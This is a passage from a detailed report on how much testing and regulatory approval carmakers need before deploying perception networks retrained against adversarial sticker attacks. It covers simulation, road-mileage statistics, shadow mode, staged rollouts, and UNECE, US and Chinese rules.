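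Schreier and colleagues' result is the best evidence against the worry about coupling, because they changed only the detector and kept the planner fixed. But two features of their test made offline scores more likely to match driving performance than they would be for a carmaker. They calculated the scores from frames recorded during each detector's own drives, so the scores covered situations that the car had driven itself into. Half of the detectors had also received only half of the 72 hours of training, so some differences in quality were probably large and easy to measure. They recommend offline scores for rougher comparisons between models, and they warn that a different planner might depend on other features of the detections.

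*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring detections by how much they change the planner's output. When Schreier and colleagues tried measures of this kind, the best had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score, compared with 0.85 for the detection score.

The closest comparison to retraining is in *iPad* (2025), which tested 20 training checkpoints from two versions of one driving model. Better offline collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving, possibly because the recorded traffic did not react to the car. Better overall offline scores and progress scores went with better closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Waymo, whose researchers found a regular curve linking offline loss to closed-loop failures as they added data and computing power within one family of models. Adversarial training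 gives up ordinary accuracy for protection, so it may not follow the same curve. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in closed loop with traffic that reacts.

### One network from camera to path

This is less of a concern for end-to-end driving models, which have no separate planner to upset. A single network learns to turn images into a path, so training adjusts the planning to whatever perception errors remain. In the example of the network that reads 10% short, retraining would correct the following distance together with the reading. It would not change the steering controller or the car's mechanical lag, but they are a smaller part of the problem.

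Retraining only the perception model can disrupt the driving policy, the part that chooses the car's actions. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied end-to-end systems in which the perception model passes the policy a list of internal numbers. These numbers have no fixed meaning. Two perception models trained on the same task from different random starting weights can encode the same car ahead in different numbers, so a policy trained on one model's numbers may drive badly on the other's.

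Li, Xiao and colleagues fitted a small layer between the perception network and the driving policy to translate the new network's output into the numbers the old one produced. In their hardest case, a move from real-road data to CARLA, the layer preserved over 91% of the driving score. It took 0.91 hours to fit, compared with 22.18 hours for adapting the policy. They tested changes in starting weights, sensors and training data, but not adversarial training, which might remove details that no later layer could recover.

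Retraining everything together avoids this mismatch, but it could make any part of the car's driving worse. The weights that determine how the car responds to an altered stop sign also affect how much room it leaves a cyclist. When Zhang and colleagues retrained every module at once, UniAD and VAD still planned less accurate paths on ordinary images. Some designs may be especially sensitive because they use a learned score to choose among fixed candidate paths, often with small margins and no safety check afterwards. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) shows this in several recent planners.

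End-to-end models also make the damage harder to find. In a car with separate parts, an engineer can compare the new network's distances and lane lines with measured ones, and the planner's code stays the same. With a single network, the engineer has to judge the driving itself, which is noisy to measure. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model in CARLA at about 5 points on the driving score. The attack on UniAD in Zhang and colleagues' closed-loop test lowered its score by less than that, so a similar loss in ordinary driving could easily go unnoticed.

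## What must be tested again, and how long does it take?

Training a new network can be the quickest part of replacing an old one. Comma reported in its 2022 release *openpilot 0.9.0* that it could train a driving model from scratch in 36 hours. The network in openpilot 0.11 later spent 57 days with volunteer users before its official release. Much of the wait comes from testing, and engineers can't shorten it much by arguing that retraining changed the network only a little.

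### What the safety standards require after a change

ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that stops responding. A network that overlooks a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense, because its chips and code worked as designed. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at the car supplier Bosch, therefore places wrong outputs from a network under ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the scene in front of it.

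ISO 26262 requires an impact analysis for each change, in which engineers work out which parts of the car and which safety requirements the change affects. They then repeat the tests for those. With ordinary code, they can often show that a change affects only a small part of the system. For example, someone who edits the rule for the indicator lamps can show that the brakes never use it. But retraining usually alters every weight in the network slightly, and each weight contributes to many outputs. Willers and colleagues add that engineers can hardly trace an output back to a cause in the image, which rules out many of the usual methods for finding faults. Engineers cannot show by analysis that retraining for stop signs left cyclist detection unchanged, so they have to treat everything the network does as affected.

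ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, both in known hazardous scenes and in scenes engineers have not thought of. It also requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring the cars after sale. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained components, including the choice of training data and the monitoring of a network in use. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. After a change, the manufacturer has to find each step of the argument that relied on the old behaviour and support it with new evidence.

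None of these documents sets a required number of test miles or days. Each manufacturer chooses its evidence and defends that choice, so two firms following the same standards can take very different amounts of time. A manufacturer may also get little credit for the added protection, because ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. Willers and colleagues, however, count adversarial patches as a safety concern. An attacker can use a patch to change the road scene without access to the car, so the method spreads more easily than hacking into vehicles one at a time.

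### Tests before the car reaches the road

The easiest regression test to run compares the new network's outputs on recorded images with the old network's. Comma used to run a strict version that failed if the output changed at all. It rarely failed, it gave no information about driving, and engineers had to reset it by hand for every new model. In 2025 Comma replaced it with two tests. One plots the old output against the new for an engineer to review, and the other runs the complete software on a set track in a simulator. A retrained network is supposed to give different outputs, so the engineer has to decide which differences are acceptable.

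Willers and colleagues warn that testing repeatedly on the same recordings makes a network look better than it is. Suppose engineers train 20 candidate networks, each of which really finds 95% of pedestrians, and choose the one with the best score on 1,000 test images. Chance moves each score by about 0.7 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will typically score about 96.3%, although it is no better than the others. Adversarial training makes this mistake especially likely, because engineers have to try many attack limits and mixtures to keep the loss of clean accuracy tolerable. They need to test the chosen network on recordings that played no part in the choice.

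Hand-written safety code is far easier to retest than a perception model. The code that limits openpilot's steering compares commands with thresholds, so *openpilot 0.11* recommends testing only values near those thresholds. A perception model has no such list of thresholds to test around. Comma also plants small faults in the steering code to see whether its tests catch them, and a full round takes 30 seconds.

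Next, engineers replay recorded sensor data through the complete software on the car's own computer. According to comma's overview of its *openpilot* code, ten devices replay routes continuously, for up to 240 hours of driving a day. Replay can reveal late frames, memory faults and errors from converting the network for the car's chip, but like any offline test, it cannot reveal a steering drift.

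Closed-loop simulation can reveal a drift, but only in the situations engineers set up. *openpilot 0.10* describes 25 simulated approaches, at various speeds, that comma ran to test a change in how openpilot detects stopped vehicles. Such a test finds gross errors quickly, but even a perfect result would be weak evidence about rare errors. If the 25 runs were a random sample of such approaches, a network that failed in 11% of them would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 25.

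Engineers can check on a test track whether retraining works as intended by putting real stickers on real signs. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a platform that combines simulation, a driving cockpit with real hardware, and physical vehicles. It offers 23 digital and 10 physical attack methods and connects to openpilot and to production cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng. It records each driver takeover in the physical cars, so engineers could compare the old network with the new one. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how well an attack's success in simulation predicts its success on a track.

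Track tests take time because each run yields one result. In the earlier break-even example, retraining cut the probability that an attack causes a crash from 5% to 1%. To support a claim that the probability is below 1%, engineers would need about 300 runs in a row without a crash. At ten minutes a run, that is 50 hours on the track for one sticker design in one kind of weather.

### How many miles would prove a network safe?

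Tests on public roads include unplanned traffic and weather, but serious crashes are rare, which makes it hard to demonstrate safety this way. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through road driving alone.

Let $\lambda$ be the probability of a death per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

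$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

Engineers can then ask which rate is so high that a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a driving system covers $n$ miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below $3/n$ per mile. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a system's rate is no higher would take $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

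The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances and the time 100 test cars would take to cover them, driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour. The last column applies the same distances to a million customer cars that each drive 30 miles a day. The rows with no events give the distance needed to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers. The other rows assume the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and give the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that they are safer.

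| Test | Miles | 100 test cars | A million customer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 9 days |
| No reported injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months | 3 hours |
| No reported crashes | 1.6 million | 1 month | 1.3 hours |
| 20% fewer deaths | 11 billion | 500 years | 1 year |
| 20% fewer injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 5 days |
| 20% fewer crashes | 65 million | 3 years | 2 days |

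Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. This holds even for a manufacturer with a large fleet, because the calculation in the last column applies only when the retrained network is driving the cars, and by then the manufacturer has released it. If the network were exactly as dangerous as an average human driver, about three people would die in those nine days.

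The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble later driving. Nine days in July include no snow and few long nights. The adversarially trained networks that Lechner and colleagues tested failed in autumn and at night. In a driver assistance system, a clean record also depends on drivers having taken over in time.

The human benchmark is debatable. Goodall (2021) points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches the average drives worse than a sober, attentive person. Kalra and Paddock's figure also includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark death rate and lengthen the test.

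Simulation could cover a large distance without risk, but it takes a lot of computing. Comma's learned simulator, a network that generates driving video, produces 12.2 frames a second on each graphics processor, and one second of simulated driving needs five frames. One processor can therefore simulate about 2.4 hours of driving in an hour. At 25 miles an hour, 275 million miles are 11 million hours of driving, which would take 1,000 processors about six months. Engineers can simulate fewer miles by concentrating on difficult scenes, but they then have to estimate how often those scenes occur on real roads, and the crash rate they calculate depends on that estimate.

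For a manufacturer deciding whether to retrain, the more useful comparison is between the new network and the old one. If the old network causes $\lambda_0$ crashes per million kilometres and the new one $\lambda_1$, the distance that each version has to cover, in millions of kilometres, is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)^2}.$$

Using 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The break-even example assumed one ordinary crash per million kilometres and a 2% increase after retraining. Detecting that increase takes about 31 billion kilometres on each version, or 21 months for the million customer cars. Detecting a 20% increase would take 340 million kilometres, which the same fleet covers in a week. So a large fleet can quickly rule out a large increase in crashes,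 but it may never drive one version long enough to measure the small increase on which the decision to retrain depends.

### Silent running in customers' cars

Shadow mode lets a manufacturer collect real driving data before release. The old network keeps driving while the new one processes the same images, and the car records where their outputs differ. The car's computer must be able to run both networks at once. Shadow mode exposes the new network to roads, weather and cameras that the engineers could not reproduce, including the small differences in camera position that Willers and colleagues list as a cause of errors. The manufacturer can also measure the processing time on a warm chip in an ordinary car.

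Deciding which network was right is harder. At 20 images a second, a million cars driving an hour a day would produce 72 billion images a day. If the two networks disagreed seriously on only one image in a million, there would be 72,000 cases a day to judge. Software would have to sort most of them, and the comparison would miss mistakes that both networks make.

A silent network also cannot cause a crash, so the $3/n$ rule gives no upper limit on its crash rate, even after 275 million silent miles. Engineers have to work out afterwards what the car would have done. Developers of self-driving cars already do this when a test driver takes control, as Kalra and Paddock describe.

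Silent running tests the new network only in places where the old network has steered the car. In the earlier example of a weak steering correction, the car would stay 0.4 metres from the lane centre, where the old network keeps it. There, the old network gives the car no sideways speed, while the new one would move it sideways at 0.12 metres a second. The log would show a small, steady disagreement instead of a lane departure. An alert engineer could follow it up in a simulator, but one who counted only large disagreements would miss it.

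Comma avoided most of these problems when it used shadow mode to estimate steering lag. A car's steering lag has a true value that hardly depends on whether the software uses the estimate, and comma could check that its estimates for each car settled on a stable number. A network's driving quality can't be checked this way because it has no such value.

Silent running is least useful for measuring protection against attacks. If there were ten attacks a year across the whole fleet, a nine-day trial would include one only about a fifth of the time. A manufacturer could use the trial to learn how often a retrained network would brake unnecessarily, but it would have to measure protection against attacks on a track or in simulation.

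### How much of the old evidence still counts?

The mileage argument strictly applies to one version of the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message from the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the argument assumes the system and its use don't change. A manufacturer that retrains its network after 275 million safe miles has no such record for the new weights.

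Starting again from zero would be too pessimistic, though. The evidence about the brakes, the steering motor and the code that limits commands does not depend on the weights. Some evidence about driving could carry over too, since two networks that give identical commands drive identical cars. A crash record for the old network therefore describes the new one up to the moment when their commands differ. If $d$ is the number of serious disagreements per million miles, and $h$ is the probability that such a disagreement leads to a crash the old network would have avoided, then roughly

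$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \le \lambda_{\text{old}} + d\,h.$$

Suppose cars using the old network have 1.9 crashes per million miles, the reported crash rate for American drivers in Kalra and Paddock's data, and the manufacturer will accept an increase of 2%. Then $d\,h$ has to stay below 0.038. If one serious disagreement in a thousand causes a crash, the networks may disagree seriously only 38 times per million miles. That is about once every 26,000 miles, or more than two years of driving for one car.

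Shadow mode can estimate $d$, but retraining slightly changes almost every output, so the commands differ from the first frame and engineers have to choose a tolerance below which a difference doesn't count. Differences within the tolerance can still add up in a closed loop, as in the lane example, and the argument doesn't account for them. The value of $h$ comes from simulation, so the simulator's errors also affect the estimate.

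The argument for reusing old mileage works best when retraining is light and leaves the driving almost unchanged. It fits adversarial training poorly, because in experiments by Zhang and colleagues the retrained models planned noticeably different paths on ordinary images. The more the new network differs from the old one, the less the old mileage counts as evidence for it.

### Releasing to a few cars first

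In a staged release, the manufacturer gives the new network to a small share of its customers and watches for problems before giving it to the rest. Suppose it starts with 10,000 of its million cars, that these together drive 300,000 miles a day, and that the old network has 1.9 crashes per million miles. If the new network doubled that rate, the manufacturer would need about 4 million miles, or two weeks of driving, to notice. Detecting a 20% increase would take more than nine months, so a manufacturer that can't wait that long has to widen the release before it could have detected such an increase.

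Installing the new network in 1% of the cars first limits the harm while crash reports are on their way. If the network doubled the crash rate, there would be 57 additional crashes a day if every car had it, compared with about one every two days if 1% did. Starting small does not save time, because the whole fleet would cover 4 million miles in a few hours.

Comma also releases its software in stages. In its overview, it warns users not to expect the nightly version to be stable, and it releases a staging version shortly before the official one. These early versions reveal many faults at little expense, but people who choose unfinished software are probably more interested in it, and perhaps more attentive, than the average customer. A manufacturer that wants a fair estimate should choose the first cars at random.

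### Firms that release new networks often

Comma releases new networks several times a year, which no firm could do if retesting were as slow as these calculations suggest. It released openpilot 0.9.9 with a new driving model on 19 June 2025. Versions 0.10, 0.10.3 and 0.11 also brought new driving models, the last on 17 March 2026, so a new model arrived about every three months. The 0.10.3 release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github commaai/openpilot v0.10.3*, also list a new design for the part of the network that handles time, so comma had changed far more than a few weights.

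Comma could not have had statistical proof of safety for each version. In July 2025 it counted about 20,000 users. If each drove 30 miles a day with the system always on, they would need 15 months to cover 275 million miles, and comma would have replaced the network several times by then. Comma can release at this pace because it relies on the attentive driver and the steering limits, and it describes openpilot as alpha-quality software for research. A carmaker selling driver assistance to the general public could use the same steering limits and driver monitoring, but would have trouble selling a car whose software it described that way. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, cannot rely on an attentive driver.

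Frequent releases can also introduce faults that earlier tests did not catch. In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver assistance system, to a limited group of owners. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla withdrew the version within a day or so and recalled 11,704 cars. It traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips, which made the networks run less consistently, so retraining was not the cause. The case still supports the earlier argument, because a change in how regularly a network delivered its outputs was enough to cause unnecessary braking, and the limited release and quick reversal kept the problem to a small part of the fleet.

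Comma's releases show that a small firm can train, convert, test and distribute new weights within months. They are weaker evidence about retraining against an attack, because comma retrains to improve ordinary driving. *openpilot 0.11* reports that users of the nightly version came to prefer the mode in which the network controls speed. User preference is a sensible way to judge whether a ride is smoother, but it is a poor measure of protection that a driver may never need. Users would probably prefer the existing network to an adversarially trained one that steered slightly worse, even if the new one resisted every sticker attack.

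Comma trains its driving policy against disturbances. During simulated drives it adds random errors to the steering, the acceleration and the timing of commands, which teaches the policy to recover. These errors are much milder than a worst-case change to the image, but comma adds them in closed loop, so the policy trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. Adversarial training could in principle also run in closed loop, but it would need much more computation, because the program would have to search for a harmful image change at many points in every simulated drive.

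Speed matters most once an attack is public. With a process like comma's, a manufacturer might start retraining the day a sticker design appears and finish in 36 hours. If the new network then needed the same 57 days of trial use, the sticker would work on customers' cars for about two months. A competent attacker could optimise a new sticker against the updated network soon after its release. The manufacturer could keep up only by shortening the trial or by using a faster defence until the retrained network was ready.

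## Who must approve a retrained network?

A manufacturer that has trained and tested new weights may still need permission to install them. In Europe, the manufacturer first judges whether the update affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, goes to that authority. In the United States, nobody approves the update in advance. In China, the industry ministry must approve updates to automated driving functions. The law also creates pressure to update, because a European approval obliges the manufacturer to respond to new attacks on cars it has already sold.

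Type approval in Europe and Japan rests largely on regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) under a 1958 agreement. A car model needs a separate approval under each regulation that applies to it, such as Regulation 79 for steering or Regulation 152 for emergency braking. An authority in one member country grants the approval, and the other member countries accept it.

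### New weights count as a software update

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software changes. It defines software as the part of an electronic control system "that consists of digital data and instruction". A network's weights are digital data, so replacing them is a software update even if the program that runs the network is unchanged. The definition has no lower limit, so even a light retraining counts.

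The authority audits the manufacturer's procedure for handling updates, which the Regulation calls a software update management system, rather than examining every update. It then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes this as very different from conventional regulations, because the agency's staff assess a management system and interview the people involved. They also test a sample car to see whether the manufacturer has done what its documents describe. According to *Software updates*, from the Dutch authority RDW, the system has to cover development, production and the period after production.

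Under the procedure, the manufacturer has to identify every software version in an approved system, together with a checksum or similar code that reveals any alteration. It has to find out which other systems depend on the changed one and confirm that the update suits the hardware in each target car. It then has to judge whether the update affects an approved system, and UN Regulation 156 lists three things to consider:

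- whether entries in the documents submitted for approval need to change;
- whether the old test results still cover the car;
- whether any change to the car's functions affects its approval.

The manufacturer records its answers, notes whether it asked an authority for approval, and confirms that the update passed its tests. An authority can ask for these records at any time.

If the manufacturer concludes that an approval is affected, it notifies the authority that granted it. The authority can accept that the changed system still complies or ask for a new report from a technical service, a laboratory that tests cars on its behalf. It then confirms the approval, extends it to the new version or refuses. Regulation 156 sets out this choice for changes to the update process itself, and the regulations on steering and other systems follow the same pattern. Regulation 156 sets no deadline for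 the authority and has no faster route for urgent security updates.

An inspector can partly follow these decisions through a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so R79SWIN identifies all the software that a car's steering approval depends on. The manufacturer must change the number only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with different perception weights can show the same number when an inspector reads it through the diagnostic port. The manufacturer's own register still records the retraining, because it must list the software versions and checksums behind each number before and after every update.

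Regulation 156 also requires a car to restore its old software, or reach a safe state, if a wireless update fails halfway. This requirement does not cover a network that installs correctly but drives worse than the old one.

### A lane-keeping network and a speed-limit display

Suppose an authority has approved a car's lane-keeping function under Regulation 79, and the manufacturer then uses adversarial training on the lane-keeping network. To get the approval, the manufacturer declared a speed range and a maximum sideways acceleration. A technical service then drove the car round marked curves, and the car passed if it did not cross a lane marking.

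The declared values and the car's functions stay the same after retraining, but it is hard to know whether the old test results still cover the car. Engineers cannot determine this by analysis, because retraining alters almost every weight, so a careful manufacturer would repeat the approval tests, perhaps with the technical service watching. If the car passes within its declared values, the manufacturer can record the result and send out the weights without a new approval. If the retrained network steers less precisely and the manufacturer has to lower the declared top speed, the approval needs an extension and the R79SWIN changes.

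Passing these curve tests is much easier than showing that the retrained network drives as well as the old one. The car in the earlier steering-bias example, which settled 0.4 metres off centre, would pass. So would a car with a retrained network that settled 0.8 metres off centre, only 5 centimetres inside the line.

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance, which warns the driver about speeding, in all new cars since July 2024. This function usually relies on the same network that reads signs for the speed-limit display, so retraining that network usually affects an approved system. To approve the function, a technical service checks on a long test drive that the car has the right limit for at least 90% of the distance. If the network serves only a display that no rule covers, the update affects no approved system, and the manufacturer only has to file its reasoning.

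If the pass mark is 90%, a network whose accuracy falls from 94% to 91% keeps its approval, although its errors have grown by half. A network that falls from 96% to 89%, as in Lechner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, would fail. Test drives on ordinary roads include no attacked signs, so the manufacturer gets no credit for the added protection. Retraining can raise the score in such a test only if it also improves how well the network reads ordinary signs.

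One perception model may supply lane lines for steering, distances for emergency braking and signs for speed assistance. A manufacturer that retrains the model to resist stickers on signs has to reconsider the approvals for all three functions, even if no attack has ever targeted braking.

### Cars that left the factory years ago

UNECE designed its approvals around the sale of new cars, so updates to older ones fit awkwardly. Its members have been adjusting the rules since, and in November 2025 they adopted a revised version of Regulation 156 (the 01 series of amendments). The *UN R156* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists 42 votes in favour and none against.

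The original text did not require manufacturers to use the RXSWIN. According to an interpretation summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the new series requires a manufacturer updating registered cars to assign an RXSWIN to every approval it assesses for the update, except for systems it does not plan to update at all. The manufacturer of the shared perception model would need numbers for steering and braking before it could retrain, and authorities could more easily see which approvals it had considered. The manufacturer would still make the first decision.

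Updates to older cars raise a separate difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer sold a model in 2023, fitted a better camera from 2025, and retrains the old network for the 2023 cars in 2027. The factory no longer builds that design, and the regulation may have become stricter, so it is unclear which requirements the update should meet.

France proposed amendments to the UN regulations in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes the later official version, which covers thirteen regulations, including those on steering, emergency braking and driver assistance. A manufacturer could apply for separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, and technical services would avoid repeating tests where possible. The manufacturer could also keep extending an approval for registered cars after it stopped building the model, because the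 authority would not treat production as permanently ended.

The proposal is not yet law. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles discussed it in September 2026 and put a revised text on the agenda of its next session. The proposal would be useful against attacks because the oldest cars, such as the Teslas in McAfee's demonstration, tend to have the weakest networks. But it would only make a fix easier to approve, and the manufacturer would still have to pay for the fix.

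### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which votes on all these rules, adopted the first worldwide regulations for self-driving cars. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, the forum adopted identical rules in two votes, one for each of two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 Agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong to a similar 1998 agreement that does not provide for this.

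The rules apply to automated driving systems, such as those in driverless taxis, but not to driver assistance, such as lane keeping in an ordinary family car, however advanced its network.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026), reprinted from the UN's news service, sets out the main duties. An auditor must check how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must demonstrate sound design, validation and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and road trials, and its test environments must meet strict criteria for credibility. It must keep monitoring and reporting the cars' performance after sale, and each car must store safety data.

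The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, the written argument described earlier. In March 2026, one of the group's chairs told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

New weights that pass a fixed test are legally as good as the old ones, but under rules that require a safety case, the manufacturer has to revisit every argument that used evidence about the old weights, which could be most of them. The safety case can, however, include evidence about attacks that the speed-assistance test doesn't cover. If the manufacturer's monitoring shows that stickers on signs are a real danger, it can argue that better resistance to them lowers the risk, and weigh this against a small loss elsewhere.

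Late in the drafting, it was still undecided how much the rules should require after a software change. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists, under November 2025, a British proposal to delete a paragraph on validating software updates. Even without such a paragraph, the audited safety management would cover retraining, because it applies throughout the system's life. Regulation 156 also applies to any car, van or lorry that permits software updates, whether or not it drives itself.

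Under the 1958 Agreement, the rules should take effect on about 30 January 2027. The Secretary-General sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to member countries on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption, according to the UN's formal notice (2026). A UNECE official also told AFP that the rules would take effect in January 2027, but the UN's news service expected this roughly one month after the vote.

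European authorities can already approve some fully automated cars. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how they approve the driving systems. The newest UN rule for driver assistance is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. It has its own sections on monitoring cars in use, identifying software and changing an approved type, so a supervised system with a retrained network has to satisfy both this regulation and Regulation 156.

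### How Germany handled a second version

In December 2021 the German authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot, which drives a Mercedes in slow motorway traffic and allows the driver to look away. The approval came under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, which then limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour. Later amendments raised the limit to 130. Mercedes developed a version for 95 kilometres an hour and obtained a new KBA approval for it in December 2024. Owners of existing cars could get the new version by wireless update or in a workshop.

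The case shows that a European authority can approve new software for an automated system and that cars already sold can receive it. Mercedes had to seek approval, though, because the top speed is part of what the KBA had approved. It would have been harder to decide whether a retrained perception model with the same top speed needed approval, since every figure in the original approval could have stayed the same. The three years between the two approvals are also a poor guide to how long an authority takes, because Mercedes had to wait for the amended regulation and do the engineering.

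### The United States and China

In the United States, a manufacturer does not need government approval before it sells a car. The road safety agency, NHTSA, writes safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet them. The federal standards include no test of lane-keeping, so a manufacturer can retrain a lane-keeping network and send it to every customer on the same day. Under this system, comma releases new weights for openpilot without having to extend an approval.

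US regulators intervene after deployment. A manufacturer that finds a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must notify NHTSA within five working days, then recall the cars and fix them free of charge. The fix can be a wireless update, as it was when Tesla recalled version 10.3 of its driver assistance system.

Under the same rule, a manufacturer's obligations depend on how it describes a retrained network. It must announce a recall if it decides that vulnerability to stickers is a defect, but it can release the new weights without an announcement if it calls them an improvement. Calling them an improvement is easier to defend as long as nobody has documented an attack on a car in ordinary use. The American system therefore removes the legal delay before retraining, but nobody outside the company checks whether the new network brakes for no reason, and the manufacturer bears the cost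 later if it does.

The United States voted for the June 2026 rules under the 1998 Agreement, which leaves each country to put them into its own law. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the US representative told UNECE's working party in January 2026 that the country intended to publish the draft for public comment. Until US law changes, manufacturers there can still retrain a network without anyone's approval.

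China is stricter about automated driving, and since 2021 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has required manufacturers to get its approval before adding or updating such functions wirelessly. GB 44496-2024, a mandatory standard for software updates in general, has applied to new models since the start of 2026 and broadly resembles Regulation 156.

On 30 July 2026 China also published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which drive the car but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over under their stated conditions. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the ministry plans to build on the global rules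 and add more detailed technical requirements. These would probably mean more fixed tests, which an adversarially trained network would have to pass again even if retraining had made it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

For driver assistance, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025. The Chinese rules thus resemble the UN rules in giving manufacturers more freedom to retrain a supervised system than one meant to drive alone.

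### A duty to respond to attacks

So far the law has mostly given manufacturers reasons to leave a network as it is, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), on cyber security, gives them a reason to change it. European authorities have applied it to new car models since July 2022, and the manufacturer's duties last until the final car of that model is off the road.

Under this regulation, a manufacturer must continually monitor its cars for attacks, using data from the vehicles and other sources. If it finds a threat that needs a response, it must reduce the risk "within a reasonable timeframe". At least once a year, it must report to the authority and confirm that its protective measures still work. If they do not, the authority can demand a remedy, and it can withdraw the manufacturer's cyber security certificate if the response is inadequate. Without the certificate, the manufacturer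 can lose approval for the cars that depend on it. Regulation 156 is milder on this point because existing approvals remain valid when an update certificate expires.

It is less clear whether this covers a sticker on a road sign. An annex lists the threats every manufacturer must consider, and most concern computers and networks, such as hacked servers, forged messages and malicious updates. Two entries are closer to perception. One covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and the other covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor. The list does not mention altered signs, lane markings or camera scenes.

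Regulation 155 does not list sticker attacks, but it seems to require manufacturers to consider them. Manufacturers must consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed ones, and researchers have published sticker attacks since 2017, so a manufacturer could hardly claim not to know about them. A sticker in front of a camera also resembles a listed threat, a magnet beside a gearbox sensor, because both change what a working sensor measures. A manufacturer could argue that sticker attacks fall outside the regulation, since it defines cyber security as protection from threats "to electrical or electronic components" and the person who puts up a sticker never touches the car, but this reading looks weaker.

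The standard countermeasure listed for sensor manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not help. For falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing several sources, which suits a camera better. A car could compare a sign with its map, for instance. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another suitable one.

Regulation 155 does not require that measure to be retraining. It defines a mitigation as any measure that reduces risk, so a filter, a cross-check or a temporary limit on a function could satisfy it. Retraining also brings a second notification, because a manufacturer has to tell the cyber security authority about any change that affects the car's technical performance in cyber security, and adversarial training is meant to improve resistance to attack. The new weights may therefore concern the authorities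 for steering, speed assistance and cyber security. Retraining a network to give a smoother ride would not normally involve the cyber security authority.

The annual report is also a problem for retraining, because the manufacturer must confirm in it that its defence still works. In Hu and colleagues' infrared experiment, a redesigned patch undid most of the protection that retraining had given. If an attacker did the same to a deployed network, which would take only a new sticker, the manufacturer could not honestly give that confirmation. It would have to retrain again, repeat the judgement under Regulation 156 and possibly return to the authorities.

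Neither regulation defines a reasonable timeframe. Two months might be acceptable for an attack known only from a laboratory, but hardly for one already used on public roads. A manufacturer could gain time by switching off sign reading until the new network was ready. In a recent European car, however, that would disable part of the speed assistance required by law. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to assess updates that disable functions defined in legislation, so even this temporary measure might need an authority's agreement.

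## Can the carmaker change the network, and can the car run it?

UN Regulation 155 obliges carmakers to respond to attacks, but many buy their perception model inside a camera unit, and only the supplier can change it. Carmakers that can retrain the model themselves are limited by the car's computing power, because a network usually has to be larger to resist attacks and still perform as well as before.

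### Buying the network with the chip

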